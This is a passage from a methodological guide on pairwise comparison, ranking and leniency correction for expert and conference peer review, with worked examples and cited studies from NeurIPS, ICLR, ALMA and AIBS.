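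*Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) reanalyzed 101 sets of comparisons and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. A simulation study, *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* (2022), recommends 41 per item. The numbers differ partly because the simulation was designed to find how many comparisons are needed to estimate reliability accurately.

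These are averages over very different tasks. In Kinnear and colleagues' data, the number of comparisons per item explained only 28% of the variation in reliability among the studies with non-adaptive pairing. Reliability stayed below 0.8 in three food-tasting studies with more than a hundred comparisons per item, probably because people like different foods. In another study, nine novices produced a reliability of 0.76, but when Kinnear and colleagues repeatedly split them at random into two groups, the groups' results typically correlated at just 0.26. They therefore advise aiming for at least 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. Splitting the experts this way is also a good check for a laboratory, because it shows directly whether other experts would have produced the same order. However, 77 of the 101 sets came from education. Research reports are longer than school essays, and experts may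 differ more about what makes a report good.

For a very large batch, a rough order may be enough. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues, 2026) ranked 1,000 ICLR submissions using a language model's comparisons of 20,000 random pairs. A ranking based on 5,000 comparisons separated accepted from rejected papers almost as well.

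### When comparing beats scoring

Shah and colleagues prove that, as judgments accumulate, the error shrinks at the same rate with scores as with comparisons, even though a score can take many values and a comparison only two. The error also grows at the same rate with the number of items under both methods. Only a constant factor differs, so the choice between the methods depends on how noisy a single judgment of each kind is. Their bounds on that factor are too loose to give a practical threshold.

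Suppose an expert could either score two reports of nearly equal quality or say which is better, and the errors follow a bell curve. Knowing only which report came out ahead provides 2/π, or about 64%, as much information as knowing the difference between their scores. Comparing is therefore more informative if it lowers the variance of the error in the difference by more than 36%. An expert's leniency doesn't affect this result, because it cancels out of the difference between their two scores, just as it does in a comparison. Leniency matters when different experts score different reports and nobody corrects for it.

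Shah and colleagues' experiments with online workers are consistent with this. When workers judged distances between cities, comparing was much more accurate than giving numbers and took a median of 84 seconds instead of 305. Estimates from five workers' comparisons had about half the squared error of estimates from five workers' numbers. When workers counted spelling mistakes, comparing was only slightly more accurate, and estimates from the two methods had almost the same squared error, although comparisons still recovered the order better. Shah and colleagues suggest first trying both methods on a few items with known answers. Research has few such items, but a laboratory can at least test which method makes two groups of experts agree more for the same hours of work.

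Trained examiners resemble research reviewers more closely, and the advantage of pairwise comparison nearly disappears with them. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, used 150 exam essays of about 500 words. Sixteen examiners had compared random pairs, and 17 others had marked every essay. Benton and Gallacher also replaced each real comparison with an artificial one, based on which of the two essays a marker had given the higher mark. They then checked how well each set of results predicted the same students' other English grades.

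| Method | Examiner time per essay | Correlation with language coursework | Correlation with literature grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 13 comparisons per essay | 23.5 minutes | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| The same comparisons, taken from marks | 93.8 minutes | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| One mark | 7 minutes | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Mean of two marks | 14 minutes | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Mean of two marks, adjusted for each marker's use of the scale | 14 minutes | 0.58 | 0.65 |
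| Mean of 17 marks | 119 minutes | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Comparisons derived from the examiners' marks predicted about as well as direct comparisons, so seeing two essays side by side didn't improve the examiners' judgment. Comparing worked better than a single mark because it combined many quick judgments in a statistical model. Two marks worked as well as comparing and took less time. However, the marking times are examiners' rough estimates, and the study covered only one kind of essay. Even so, an expert panel that understands its scale well probably has less to gain from comparisons than online workers guessing distances.

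### Ranking small sets

Reading is the most time-consuming part of comparing research. Suppose experts make 600 comparisons among 100 reports. If every comparison involves two reports that the expert hasn't seen before, this takes 1,200 readings. An expert who ranks five reports makes ten comparisons from five readings, so 60 such rankings produce 600 comparisons from 300 readings.

Those 600 comparisons contain less information than 600 separate ones. Each report appears in twelve of them, but only three people have read it, and one who misreads it can get four comparisons wrong at once. An analyst who fits the Bradley–Terry model as if the comparisons were independent will get standard errors that are too small. An extension called the Plackett–Luce model avoids counting a ranking as many separate answers by treating it as a series of choices: the best report from the whole set, then the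 best of those left, and so on. Neither model can make up for each report having only a few readers.

ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, has had applicants rank one another's research proposals since 2021. Each team that applies for observing time names one member to rank ten other proposals from 1 to 10, without ties. If the reviewer doesn't finish, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal. Every proposal gets ten ranks, which ALMA combines without a meeting. Before 2021, panels of six to eight people scored about a hundred proposals each and then met to discuss roughly the best 70%.

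Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, compared the two systems over 13 rounds and more than 160,000 reviews. To make the systems comparable, they used the panels' scores to simulate rankings of ten.

| | Ranking by applicants | Panels before discussion | Panels after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical spread of one proposal's ranks (standard deviation) | 2.63 | 2.59 | 2.40 |
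| Chance that two reviewers order a pair the same way | 0.56–0.57 | 0.56–0.57 | 0.63–0.71 |

If reviewers ranked at random, the ranks would have a spread of about 2.9, and two reviewers would agree on half of all pairs. About 26% of the proposals ranked by applicants came first in one reviewer's set and last in another's, compared with about 41% expected from random ranking. The rankings therefore reflected real differences between the proposals, but only weakly.

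The agreement on pairs can be converted into the reliability used earlier. If quality and errors follow bell curves, two reviewers order a pair the same way with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

and agreement of 0.56 to 0.57 implies that one review has a reliability *r* of about 0.2. This is in the same range as first-round scores at ICLR. By the Spearman–Brown formula, ten readers raise it to about 0.7. Three readers would reach only 0.43, however many comparisons their rankings contained.

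Ranking thus made ALMA's reviewers no more consistent than panelists who gave scores, at least before the panelists talked. An earlier study, *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022), is a little less favorable to ranking. It converted the scores from the last panel round into ranks and found a spread of 2.4 even before discussion, against 2.6 for the new system. Neither comparison isolates the effect of ranking, because ALMA also began hiding applicants' names that year and opened reviewing to students and other junior researchers. The second change probably mattered little, since agreement hardly varied with career stage. The panels agreed more after discussion, but some of that increase may reflect conformity rather than better judgment.

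The gain for ALMA was practical, because its panels had grown to 158 people who had to travel to a meeting. The new system gets ten opinions on each of about 1,600 proposals without a meeting. Proposals are short, though, and nobody could read ten full research papers as carefully. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) proposes that conferences have authors rank ten short summaries at a time, at about six minutes each, and save full reviews for the finalists. In the paper's simulations, this selects better papers in little more than half the reviewing hours. The simulations assume that ranking a summary is no noisier than a full review is today, which nobody has measured. A summary may also hide a flaw in the experiment that a careful reader of the full paper would find.

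### Asking how many times better

Experts can also say how much better one report is than another, for example that it is worth ten times as much. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, argues that asking for such a ratio is more concrete than asking what a piece of research is worth. The logarithm of each ratio estimates the difference in quality between two reports, and ordinary least squares can combine these estimates. Unlike a simple preference, a ratio shows how far apart two reports are even if the better one is always preferred.

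Experts find such ratios hard to give. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to compare the value of 15 works, ranging from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The researchers came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good. They ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how much more valuable one work was than another. One researcher rated their top work about 100,000 times as valuable as their bottom one, while another put the ratio at several trillion.

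Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. One rated work A twice as valuable as work B, B 100 times as valuable as C, and C twice as valuable as D. These ratings imply that A is 400 times as valuable as D, but the researcher put the ratio at 33 when comparing the two directly. Another researcher's answers implied ratios of both 10 and 50,000 for the same pair. Each person spent only an hour or two on the task, and some weren't sure what "value" meant.

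A second experiment came closer to alignment research. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), Sempere had six researchers value nine grants in two ways, by comparing grants directly with each other and by comparing each grant with a reference grant for its category. The researchers gave ranges they were 90% sure of, and the same person's two ranges for a grant often didn't overlap. After an hour of discussion, the researchers' final ranges mostly overlapped, which Sempere notes could reflect shared knowledge or social pressure. Many of the researchers assigned most of the total value to a single grant, so the differences in value clearly mattered to them, even though they couldn't state them consistently. Sempere recommends the methods for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements, but not for important decisions.

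A laboratory could still use ratios to find pairs for its experts to discuss. It should rely more on the order than on the numbers. It should also ask about some pairs both directly and through a third report, to see how far it can trust the answers.

### Cycles, unlike reports and missing levels

Experts' answers can also contradict each other even when they give no numbers. If experts prefer G to H, H to K, and K to G, no ranking fits all three answers, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the three reports equal ratings. Often one answer is a mistake, and more comparisons will outweigh it. But a cycle can also come from a consistent way of judging. Suppose G ranks first of the three in rigor, second in importance and third in clarity, H ranks second, third and first, and K ranks third, first and second. An expert who always prefers the report that is better on two of the three criteria will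 prefer G to H, H to K, and K to G.

If the same cycle keeps appearing with new experts, a single scale of quality is the wrong model, and separate comparisons on rigor and importance would be more useful. A ranking can't reveal a cycle within one expert's judgments because it puts the reports in a single order. The app in Sempere's first experiment also prevented cycles because it used each answer to decide which pair to show next.

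Some pairs of reports are hard to compare. An expert may be able to rank two experiments on deception but have no good way to choose between one of them and a mathematical proof. Without such pairs, the laboratory can't put the two areas in a common ranking, but if it forces the expert to choose, the answer may mostly reflect which kind of work the expert likes. The laboratory can keep separate rankings if it doesn't need a common one. If it has to divide one budget between the areas, it should ask several people who know both fields to compare those pairs on the question it faces, such as which project deserves another month of work.

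Pairwise comparisons only rank reports relative to each other, so they can't by themselves show whether quality has improved from one batch to the next. The laboratory can fix this by mixing into each new batch a few older reports that its experts have already compared. Comparing the new reports with these puts every report on the same scale.

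## Correcting for lenient and harsh reviewers

A reviewer's leniency shifts their scores but cancels out in pairwise comparisons. A laboratory that has recorded who gave each score can estimate each reviewer's leniency and subtract it. How well this works depends mostly on how many reports each reviewer has read and how many of those reports other reviewers have also read.

### Recognizing a harsh reviewer

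A reviewer's average score is a poor guide to leniency, because a low average may just mean that the reviewer got weak reports. MacKay and colleagues give an example from a university's internal grant competition, in which 11 assessors scored 43 proposals, with two assessors per proposal. (They altered the data to protect the participants but kept its statistical properties.) One assessor's scores averaged 61.0, well below the panel's average of 66.9. But the other assessors' scores for the same proposals were lower still after correcting for those assessors' own leniency or harshness, and MacKay and colleagues estimated that the first assessor was 8.7 points too lenient.

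The analyst should therefore compare reviewers on the reports they share. For each report, the analyst subtracts the other reviewers' average score from this reviewer's score, and then averages the differences. In the example of the six reports, Reviewer 1 scored A and B two points below Reviewer 3, and C and D four points below Reviewer 2, for an average of −3. The same calculation gives +3 for Reviewer 2 and 0 for Reviewer 3. The signs are right, but the true leniencies of Reviewers 1 and 2 are −2 and +2. The estimates are too large because the calculation doesn't adjust for how lenient or harsh the other reviewers are.

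When a reviewer has scored only a few reports, the average difference between their scores and other reviewers' scores is mostly noise. In the NeurIPS 2014 data, leniency had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If a reviewer reads four papers, each with two other reviewers, noise and the other reviewers' leniency give the average difference a standard error of 0.7 points, so a reviewer who seems a point too harsh may be ordinary. With twenty papers, the standard error is 0.3. Looking at the difference on each report also helps, since a harsh reviewer should score below the others on most reports, while one very low score suggests a disagreement about that report.

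Severity can also depend on the circumstances. Cortes and Lawrence found some evidence that reviews submitted late were shorter, less confident and more generous. How much evaluators differ in leniency also varies by task. When Goldberg and colleagues fitted the additive model to their ratings of reviews at NeurIPS 2022, the variance of leniency was about 0.45 times the variance of quality for most groups of evaluators, and 0.78 times for authors who rated the reviews of their own papers. The ratio was 0.19 for the 2014 paper scores. A laboratory should therefore make its own estimate rather than borrow one from another panel.

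### Differences between research areas

Reviewers in different fields may also use the same scale differently. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sorted 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2026 into 219 topics and compared papers with the same mean score. Among papers that scored about 5.0, the acceptance rate averaged 52.6% in the five topics with the highest rates and 6.6% in the five with the lowest.

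That ratio is the largest Xu and colleagues report, and it is a poor guide to how much two topics typically differ. In 2026, again at a score of about 5.0, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics was 6.2 percentage points, and topics at the 90th and 10th percentiles were 15.3 points apart. Some of this variation is due to chance. If two topics each had 80 papers and the same underlying acceptance rate of 30%, their observed rates would typically differ by about 5 points. Chance produces a much larger gap when the five highest of 55 topics are compared with the five lowest. Still, topic improved the prediction of acceptance after Xu and colleagues accounted for score and year, and chance alone would produce an improvement that large less than 2% of the time.

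Xu and colleagues warn that their results do not prove unequal treatment, because two papers with the same score may not be equally good. If the reviewers in one field are harsh and the area chairs know it, the chairs should accept that field's papers at lower scores. Acceptance rates at the same score would then differ between fields because the process was fair. The public data can't distinguish this from an unjustified preference for a fashionable topic. Xu and colleagues tested one simple explanation, that the topics needing the highest scores for acceptance have the most expert reviewers. They found no support for it, but their only measure of expertise was the reviewers' stated confidence. They object that chairs make any adjustment in their heads, where nobody can check it.

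As with pairwise comparisons, a statistical correction can put two fields on a common scale only if some people review work in both. MacKay and colleagues suggest comparing panels' standards using the reports that one panel refers to another, as panels did in Britain's 2008 assessment of university research. This assumes that reviewers are as severe outside their own specialty as inside it, which is doubtful.

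### Correcting the six reports

The crudest correction subtracts each reviewer's average from all of that reviewer's scores. In the six-report example, the averages are 3.5 for Reviewer 1, 6.75 for Reviewer 2 and 5.25 for Reviewer 3. Report A's scores of 5 from Reviewer 1 and 7 from Reviewer 3 become 1.5 and 1.75, with a mean of 1.63.

| Report | True quality | Raw mean | After subtracting reviewers' averages | After least squares |
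|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 1.63 | 7 |
| E | 6 | 7 | 1.00 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 0.88 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 4 | −0.38 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | −1.13 | 4 |
| F | 3 | 4 | −2.00 | 3 |

This is much better than the raw means, but it puts E above C, although they are equally good. The method assumes that every reviewer got equally good reports, but Reviewer 1's reports had an average quality of 5.5 and Reviewer 3's had 5.25. Their average scores therefore differ by only 1.75 points, although their leniencies differ by 2. Half of this 0.25-point shortfall becomes the gap between C and E. The error would be larger if one reviewer had received most of the good reports.

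Least squares avoids the assumption by estimating quality and leniency together. It looks for the values that leave the smallest total squared error,

$$\min_{q,\,b} \sum_{i,j} (s_{ij} - q_i - b_j)^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j b_j = 0$$

where the sum covers only the scores that reviewers actually gave. The calculation is short enough here to do by hand.

1. Subtract each report's raw mean from its scores, so that the report's quality drops out. Reviewer 1's scores for A, B, C and D become −1, −1, −2 and −2, which add up to −6. Reviewer 2's add up to +6 and Reviewer 3's to 0.
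2. Work out what these sums should be. Every two reviewers share two reports, so Reviewer 1's sum should equal $2b_1 - b_2 - b_3$. Because the leniencies add up to zero, that is the same as $3b_1$.
3. Divide the sums by three. The leniencies are −2, +2 and 0.
4. Subtract each reviewer's leniency from their scores. A's 5 and 7 both become 7, and the two reviewers of every other report also agree exactly.

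The method recovers all six true qualities, but it gets their overall level right partly by luck, because the true leniencies in this example average zero. Determining that level requires information beyond the scores, such as a set of fixed reference reports.

### What noise does to the correction

Suppose Reviewer 1 misreads report C and gives it a 1 instead of a 4. C's estimate falls from 6 to 4.5, as it would with a plain average. But the least-squares fit also makes Reviewer 1 look harsher than before (−2.5) and Reviewer 2 more lenient (+2.5). The estimates for A and B rise by a quarter of a point and those for E and F fall by the same amount, although the scores for those four reports haven't changed. Any correction spreads mistakes like this, and a single mistake moves the other estimates further when each reviewer has read fewer reports.

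Whether the correction is still worth making depends on how large leniency is compared with noise. In the next table, three reviewers again work in pairs, and every pair reviews the same number of reports. Leniency and noise now have the variances from NeurIPS 2014 (0.24 and 1.27). The figures are the squared error that leniency, or a faulty correction for it, adds when the laboratory compares two reports, such as A and E, that had different pairs of reviewers. The cautious correction in the last column makes smaller adjustments when there is little evidence.

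| Reports per reviewer | No correction | Least squares | Cautious correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 80 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With these variances, plain least squares reduces the error only when each reviewer has read more than seven reports. Noise adds a squared error of 1.27 in every row, so even a perfect correction would reduce the total error by less than a tenth. When reviewers differ as much as they do in the six-report example, correcting for leniency is worthwhile even with very few reports. In that example, leniency alone adds a squared error of 4 to the comparison of A and E.

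The most favorable published results come from conditions like these. MacKay and colleagues simulated 15 assessors and 3,000 pieces of work, with leniency varying as much as quality did. With two assessors per piece, the plain average was off by about 10 points out of 100. Averaging needed more than six assessors per piece to reduce the error to 6 points, while least squares needed only two or three. However, each assessor read at least 400 pieces, which is more than enough to estimate anyone's leniency.

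Their grant competition is closer to what a laboratory might face, with about eight proposals per assessor. The panel funded the ten proposals with the highest plain averages. Least squares would have kept six of the ten, and a version that also used the assessors' confidence would have kept five. Nobody knows which list was best. A formal comparison of the three models slightly favored the plain average, but the result depended on the assumptions. Even after correction, only the top three proposals were reasonably sure to belong in the top ten. MacKay and colleagues conclude that the competition needed a better design, and they suspect that more than two assessors per proposal would have shown more clearly which model fits best.

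### Treating leniency as a draw from a distribution

The cautious correction starts from the assumption that most reviewers are close to average. If the true qualities of the reports were known, the best estimate of a reviewer's leniency after *m* reports would be

$$\hat b_j = \frac{m}{m + \sigma_e^2/\sigma_b^2}\;\bar d_j$$

where $\bar d_j$ is the average amount by which the reviewer's scores exceed the true qualities. The fraction in front pulls the estimate toward zero. With the NeurIPS variances, it is 0.43 for a reviewer with four papers and 0.94 for one with eighty. A reviewer who seems two points too harsh after four papers would therefore get a correction of less than one point. True qualities are not known in practice, which calls for more caution still.

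According to *Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* (2014), John Platt built the first such model for NeurIPS, then called NIPS, in 2002. It was a least-squares model with a penalty on large leniencies. For the 2013 conference, Hong Ge, Max Welling and Zoubin Ghahramani replaced the penalty with explicit bell curves for quality, leniency and noise. Cortes and Lawrence used almost the same model a year later.

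Their version is a Gaussian process, which treats all the scores as correlated quantities. Two scores for the same paper have a covariance of $\sigma_q^2$ because they share the paper's quality. Two scores from the same reviewer have a covariance of $\sigma_b^2$ because they share the reviewer's leniency. The model has only four unknown numbers, the overall mean and the variances of quality, leniency and noise, and about 6,000 scores are enough to estimate them well. The program then uses these estimates to calculate what each score would most likely have been without the reviewer's leniency. The corrected score still includes the reviewer's own opinion of the paper, which the model counts as noise rather than leniency.

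The program also drew 1,000 random sets of corrected scores that were compatible with the data and counted how often each paper would be accepted. This gives each paper a probability of acceptance, which is more useful than a corrected score alone because it shows which papers have scores too uncertain to settle the decision.

These models treat all papers as coming from one pool and all reviewers as coming from another, so they need an extra term if one area has better papers or harsher reviewers. They also leave most disagreement between reviewers in place. When Cortes and Lawrence simulated two committees with three reviewers per paper and no differences in leniency, the second committee accepted only about 63% of the papers the first accepted.

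### Stretched scales and stated confidence

Suppose one reviewer gives three reports a 4, a 5 and a 6, and another gives the same reports a 2, a 5 and an 8. Neither is more lenient, but the second uses three times as much of the scale and has three times as much influence on the differences between averages. Roos, Rothe and Scheuermann (2011), in *How to Calibrate the Scores of Biased Reviewers by Quadratic Programming*, give each reviewer a stretch as well as a shift:

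$$s_{ij} = p_j\,(q_i + e_{ij}) + b_j, \qquad p_j > 0$$

They rearrange the equation to estimate from each score the quality the reviewer perceived, then choose the stretches, shifts and qualities that make the reviewers' estimates agree as closely as possible. They require the rescaling factors to average one, because otherwise the best fit would give every report the same quality regardless of the scores.

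Roos and colleagues invented an example in which five reviewers each put their papers in the right order, but the third-worst of the nine papers gets the lowest average score. Their method restores the correct order. They also applied it to a workshop that had accepted 40 of 57 submissions, using scores from 21 reviewers. The corrected scores would have replaced two of the 40 accepted papers. Other papers moved a long way in the ranking without crossing the acceptance threshold, including one that dropped from a tie for 25th place to 39th. Roos and colleagues could not test whether these changes were improvements because they had no independent measure of quality.

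Estimating a stretch as well as a shift for each reviewer requires more overlap. Tan, Bei and colleagues (2021), in *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*, worked out exactly how much when scores contain no noise. Their test starts with each reviewer as a separate group and merges two groups whenever they have at least two reports in common. If one group ends up covering every report, the scores determine all the qualities, apart from the zero point and the unit. Otherwise they may not. Two shared reports are necessary because it takes two points to fix a straight line, whereas one is enough to fix a shift. The six-report example passes the test, since Reviewers 1 and 2 share C and D, and together they share four reports with Reviewer 3.

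Tan and colleagues also allow curved scales. The analyst chooses the kind of scale reviewers might have, such as a straight line, a curve that flattens toward the top, or any rising curve. The program then finds the paper qualities and reviewer scales that fit the scores with the smallest errors. In their tests on artificial data, the method picked better papers than plain averages, and it worked best when the analyst's assumptions were specific and roughly right. A very flexible scale can fit almost any scores, including their mistakes, and a handful of reports per reviewer is unlikely to be enough to learn a curve.

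Some methods also give confident reviews more weight. MacKay and colleagues ask assessors for a margin of error with each score and minimize

$$\sum_{i,j} \frac{(s_{ij} - q_i - b_j)^2}{\sigma_{ij}^2}$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ is the stated margin, so a score with half the margin counts four times as much. In their simulation, this took roughly one more point off the average error. But the simulated assessors knew exactly how uncertain they were. Real ones may not, and as MacKay and colleagues point out, an overconfident assessor would gain undeserved influence. When the organizers of NeurIPS 2013 added confidence to their model, it didn't predict held-out scores any better.

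### Asking reviewers to predict one another

All of these methods correct differences between reviewers, so they can't remove a bias that every reviewer of a report shares. Lu and Kong (2023), in *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior*, try to remove one kind of shared bias. Their example is a paper whose long proof impresses reviewers who haven't checked it. They ask each reviewer to vote to accept or reject, and to estimate the chance that another reviewer of the same paper would vote to accept. A paper then gets credit for doing better than its reviewers expected.

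For three reviewers who don't all agree, the score is

$$\frac{\text{share of accept votes} - a}{\sqrt{a\,(1-a)\,(P_{1} - P_{0})}}$$

Here $P_1$ is the average prediction of the reviewers who voted to accept, $P_0$ is the average prediction of those who voted to reject, and $a = P_0/(P_0 + 1 - P_1)$ is the share of accept votes that the predictions imply. Suppose two papers each get two votes to accept and one to reject. On the first paper, the accepting reviewers predict 80% and the rejecting one 60%, so $a$ is 75% and the score is −0.43. On the second, the predictions are 50% and 30%, so $a$ is 37.5% and the score is 1.35. The second paper scores higher because its share of accept votes was above what the predictions imply, while the first paper's was below.

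The denominator measures how strongly the reviewers' votes are related. If many reviewers vote almost at random, the votes will be close to expectations whatever the paper's quality, but the denominator will also be small, and dividing by it makes up for that.

Lu and Kong prove that the method ranks papers correctly as the number of reviewers grows, and their calculations show that it also makes fewer errors than plain averaging when there are few reviewers. The proof assumes that reviewers are perfect at reasoning with probabilities and that their predictions take the bias into account. A reviewer who doesn't realize that long proofs sway people will not include that effect in their prediction. The formula also makes no correction when the votes are unanimous. The method is reasonable to try on a few reports, since an extra prediction takes a reviewer very little time, but so far its support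 is theoretical.

### Using scores without a model of the reviewers

Wang and Shah proved that reducing each reviewer's scores to a ranking discards usable information, even when nothing is known about the reviewers' scales except that each reviewer gives a better report a higher score.

In the simplest case, two reviewers are each randomly assigned one of two reports. Neither reviewer can rank the reports, so a rule based on rankings can only guess which is better, and it is right half the time. Choosing the report with the higher score can do no better. If one reviewer always scores above 0.6 and the other always below 0.4, the higher score only shows which report was randomly assigned to the lenient reviewer. Wang and Shah show that for any fixed rule, there are scoring scales with which it does no better than guessing.

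A rule that uses chance can do better. It picks the report with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(|y_1 - y_2|)}{2}$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the scores and *w* is any function that rises with the gap but stays below one, such as $w(x) = x/(1+x)$. Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better report 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and the harsh reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1.

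| Who reads the better report | Scores of the better and worse report | Gap | Chance of picking the better report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 72% |
| Harsh reviewer | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.4 | 36% |

The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right 54% of the time. It works because the gap between the scores is larger when the more lenient reviewer has the better paper than when the harsher reviewer does. This is true for any two reviewers whose scores rise with paper quality, so the rule always beats guessing. The idea comes from a puzzle about two envelopes, in which a player sees one of two unknown numbers and has to say whether the other is larger.

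The theorem shows that uncalibrated scores contain more than a ranking, but it doesn't justify treating one reviewer's 7 as better than another's 6. The guaranteed advantage over guessing can be arbitrarily small, and the guarantee requires assigning reports to reviewers at random and sometimes choosing the report with the lower score. Few laboratories would want to justify that to an expert for a gain of four percentage points. If the organizers have good reason to think their reviewers' scales are roughly similar, choosing the higher score will usually do better, although it has no guarantee. When reviewers can read several reports each, the reports they have in common provide far more useful information than the size of the gap between two unconnected scores.

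### Why conferences seldom rely on corrections

Organizers who have used corrections have mostly treated them as advice. NeurIPS showed its area chairs the corrected scores next to the original ones, and the chairs used both. *Calibrating reviews of conference submissions* (Guiver, 2010) recounts that in 2009 the chairs of KDD, a data-mining conference, asked for a model that would adjust for differences between reviewers and speed up the final selection. Others gave up on corrections. John Langford, a chair of ICML 2012, wrote that the organizers had tried normalizing reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

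The main obstacle is the small number of papers per reviewer. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts a typical computer science conference, where a reviewer reads about 5 papers, with the Swiss National Science Foundation, where ten reviewers may share 350 proposals and read 80 each. The foundation does use an additive leniency model. Applying the formula for cautious estimates to the variances from NeurIPS 2014 shows that a correction could remove at most about half of the variance in leniency at the conference and 94% at the foundation.

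Weak overlap between reviewers makes this worse. Two conference reviewers rarely have more than one paper in common, and most pairs have none, so they can only be compared through a chain of other reviewers. At NeurIPS's level of noise, the estimated difference in leniency between two reviewers has a standard error of 1.6 points if they share a single paper, and 2.8 points if they are connected only by a chain of three such links. The true differences are usually well under a point. A large conference has many chains between any two reviewers, which reduces the error, but assigning papers by expertise tends to leave few chains between distant fields.

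Reviewers may also not behave as the model assumes. MacKay and colleagues note that an assessor may be more generous, or tougher, on topics they know well. Roos and colleagues describe a reviewer who marks down three good papers because the fourth is excellent, while another marks up three equally good papers because the fourth is terrible. A constant shift in each reviewer's scores doesn't fit either pattern. A harsh reviewer who has given the lowest score can't go lower, so the adjustment for that reviewer will be too large at the bottom of the scale. The models also assume that reviewers err independently, so organizers should apply them to scores given before any discussion.

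Corrections can also make reviewers trust organizers less. A reviewer who gave a paper a 4 and sees it counted as a 5.5 may feel overruled by a formula, and one who expects an adjustment may exaggerate to offset it. Even small adjustments can change decisions. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models ICLR 2026 as accepting the papers with the highest mean ratings, and calculates that moving one randomly chosen rating per paper by a single level would change the decision for about 30% of papers. Showing the corrected score next to the original, as NeurIPS did, lets a person investigate when the two differ.

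Organizers could make up for the shortage of data by using a reviewer's scores from earlier conferences. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (Ding, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) shows in a simulation that such outside information helps. But the correction can reveal who wrote an anonymous review. Suppose a paper's only review is lukewarm and public, and the paper's authors know that the reviewer was either X, who is strict, or Y, who is not. If the conference accepts the paper, it must have adjusted the score upward, so the reviewer was X.

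Ding and colleagues propose adding some randomness to the decision. For instance, the conference might accept the paper it believes is better nine times out of ten and the other paper otherwise, so that an outsider can't be sure what a decision implies. Every gain in privacy then means accepting the worse paper more often. They calculate the best possible tradeoff between privacy and accuracy for two papers and two reviewers. Up to a point, privacy increases at a constant rate as errors increase, and beyond that point more randomness gives the reviewers no further protection. Neither their paper nor the others discussed here extend the result to a whole conference.

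Most of these obstacles are smaller for a laboratory that trains an AI system. It has a few experts who may each read dozens of reports over several months, it can choose who reads what, and there are no human authors trying to identify their reviewers. It should rotate the pairs, so that every expert shares several reports with every other, and use the cautious form of the correction. It can check the result by hiding a tenth of the scores and predicting them from the rest, with and without leniency in the model. If leniency doesn't improve the predictions, the plain averages are good enough. The laboratory should repeat the check during training, because experts may grow stricter or more generous as they get used to the system's work, which would make earlier estimates of their leniency out of date.

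## Adding reviewers' rankings to their scores

A correction for leniency can't recover a preference that the reviewer had no way to record. In the example of the six reports, Reviewer 2 gave both C and E an 8. On a form with whole numbers, an 8 can stand for any opinion between 7.5 and 8.5, so Reviewer 2 may well have preferred one of them. Asking which one should take only a minute or two, because the reviewer has already read both reports, and reading and evaluating take up most of the time, as Liu and colleagues point out. (C and E happen to be equally good, so here the answer would be a guess. A form that allows ties would avoid it.)

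### Rankings at NeurIPS 2016

NeurIPS collected rankings as well as scores in 2016. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 5 on technical quality, novelty, impact and clarity. After the reviews were submitted, but before announcing decisions, the organizers asked reviewers to rank all the papers they had read. Of 3,242 reviewers, 2,189 did so. The rankings were not used in the decisions.

Reviewers often gave two papers the same score. Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017) found in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* that these ties were 10% to 15% more frequent among the 568 accepted papers and the 568 best-scoring rejected ones, which are the papers a conference most needs to tell apart.

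The rankings were broadly consistent with the scores. When a reviewer had ranked one paper above another, the median of the four scores agreed about 90% of the time. Ranking revealed preferences that the scores hadn't shown, but two reviewers who had read the same two papers agreed on their order about as often when they ranked them as when they scored them.

### Scoring first, then ranking the best

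Some funders already ask for both scores and rankings. According to *Homophily in grant evaluations*, panels at the European Research Council grade their finalists A or B, then rank the A proposals because there is usually not enough money to fund them all.

The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), which runs review panels for research funders, added a ranking step to one of its competitions in 2020. *A new approach to grant review assessments* (Gallo, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure and its results for a panel of 12 reviewers and 28 proposals.

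1. Two reviewers scored each proposal before the meeting, from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 in steps of 0.1.
2. The panel discussed the proposal, and every member without a conflict of interest gave it a final score.
3. After the last discussion, AIBS locked the scores.
4. Each reviewer saw a list of the panel's average scores and then chose, in order and without ties, the six proposals they most wanted to fund.

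AIBS usually funded about three proposals from a panel of this size. It asked reviewers to rank twice as many so that the rankings would also cover proposals just below the funding line.

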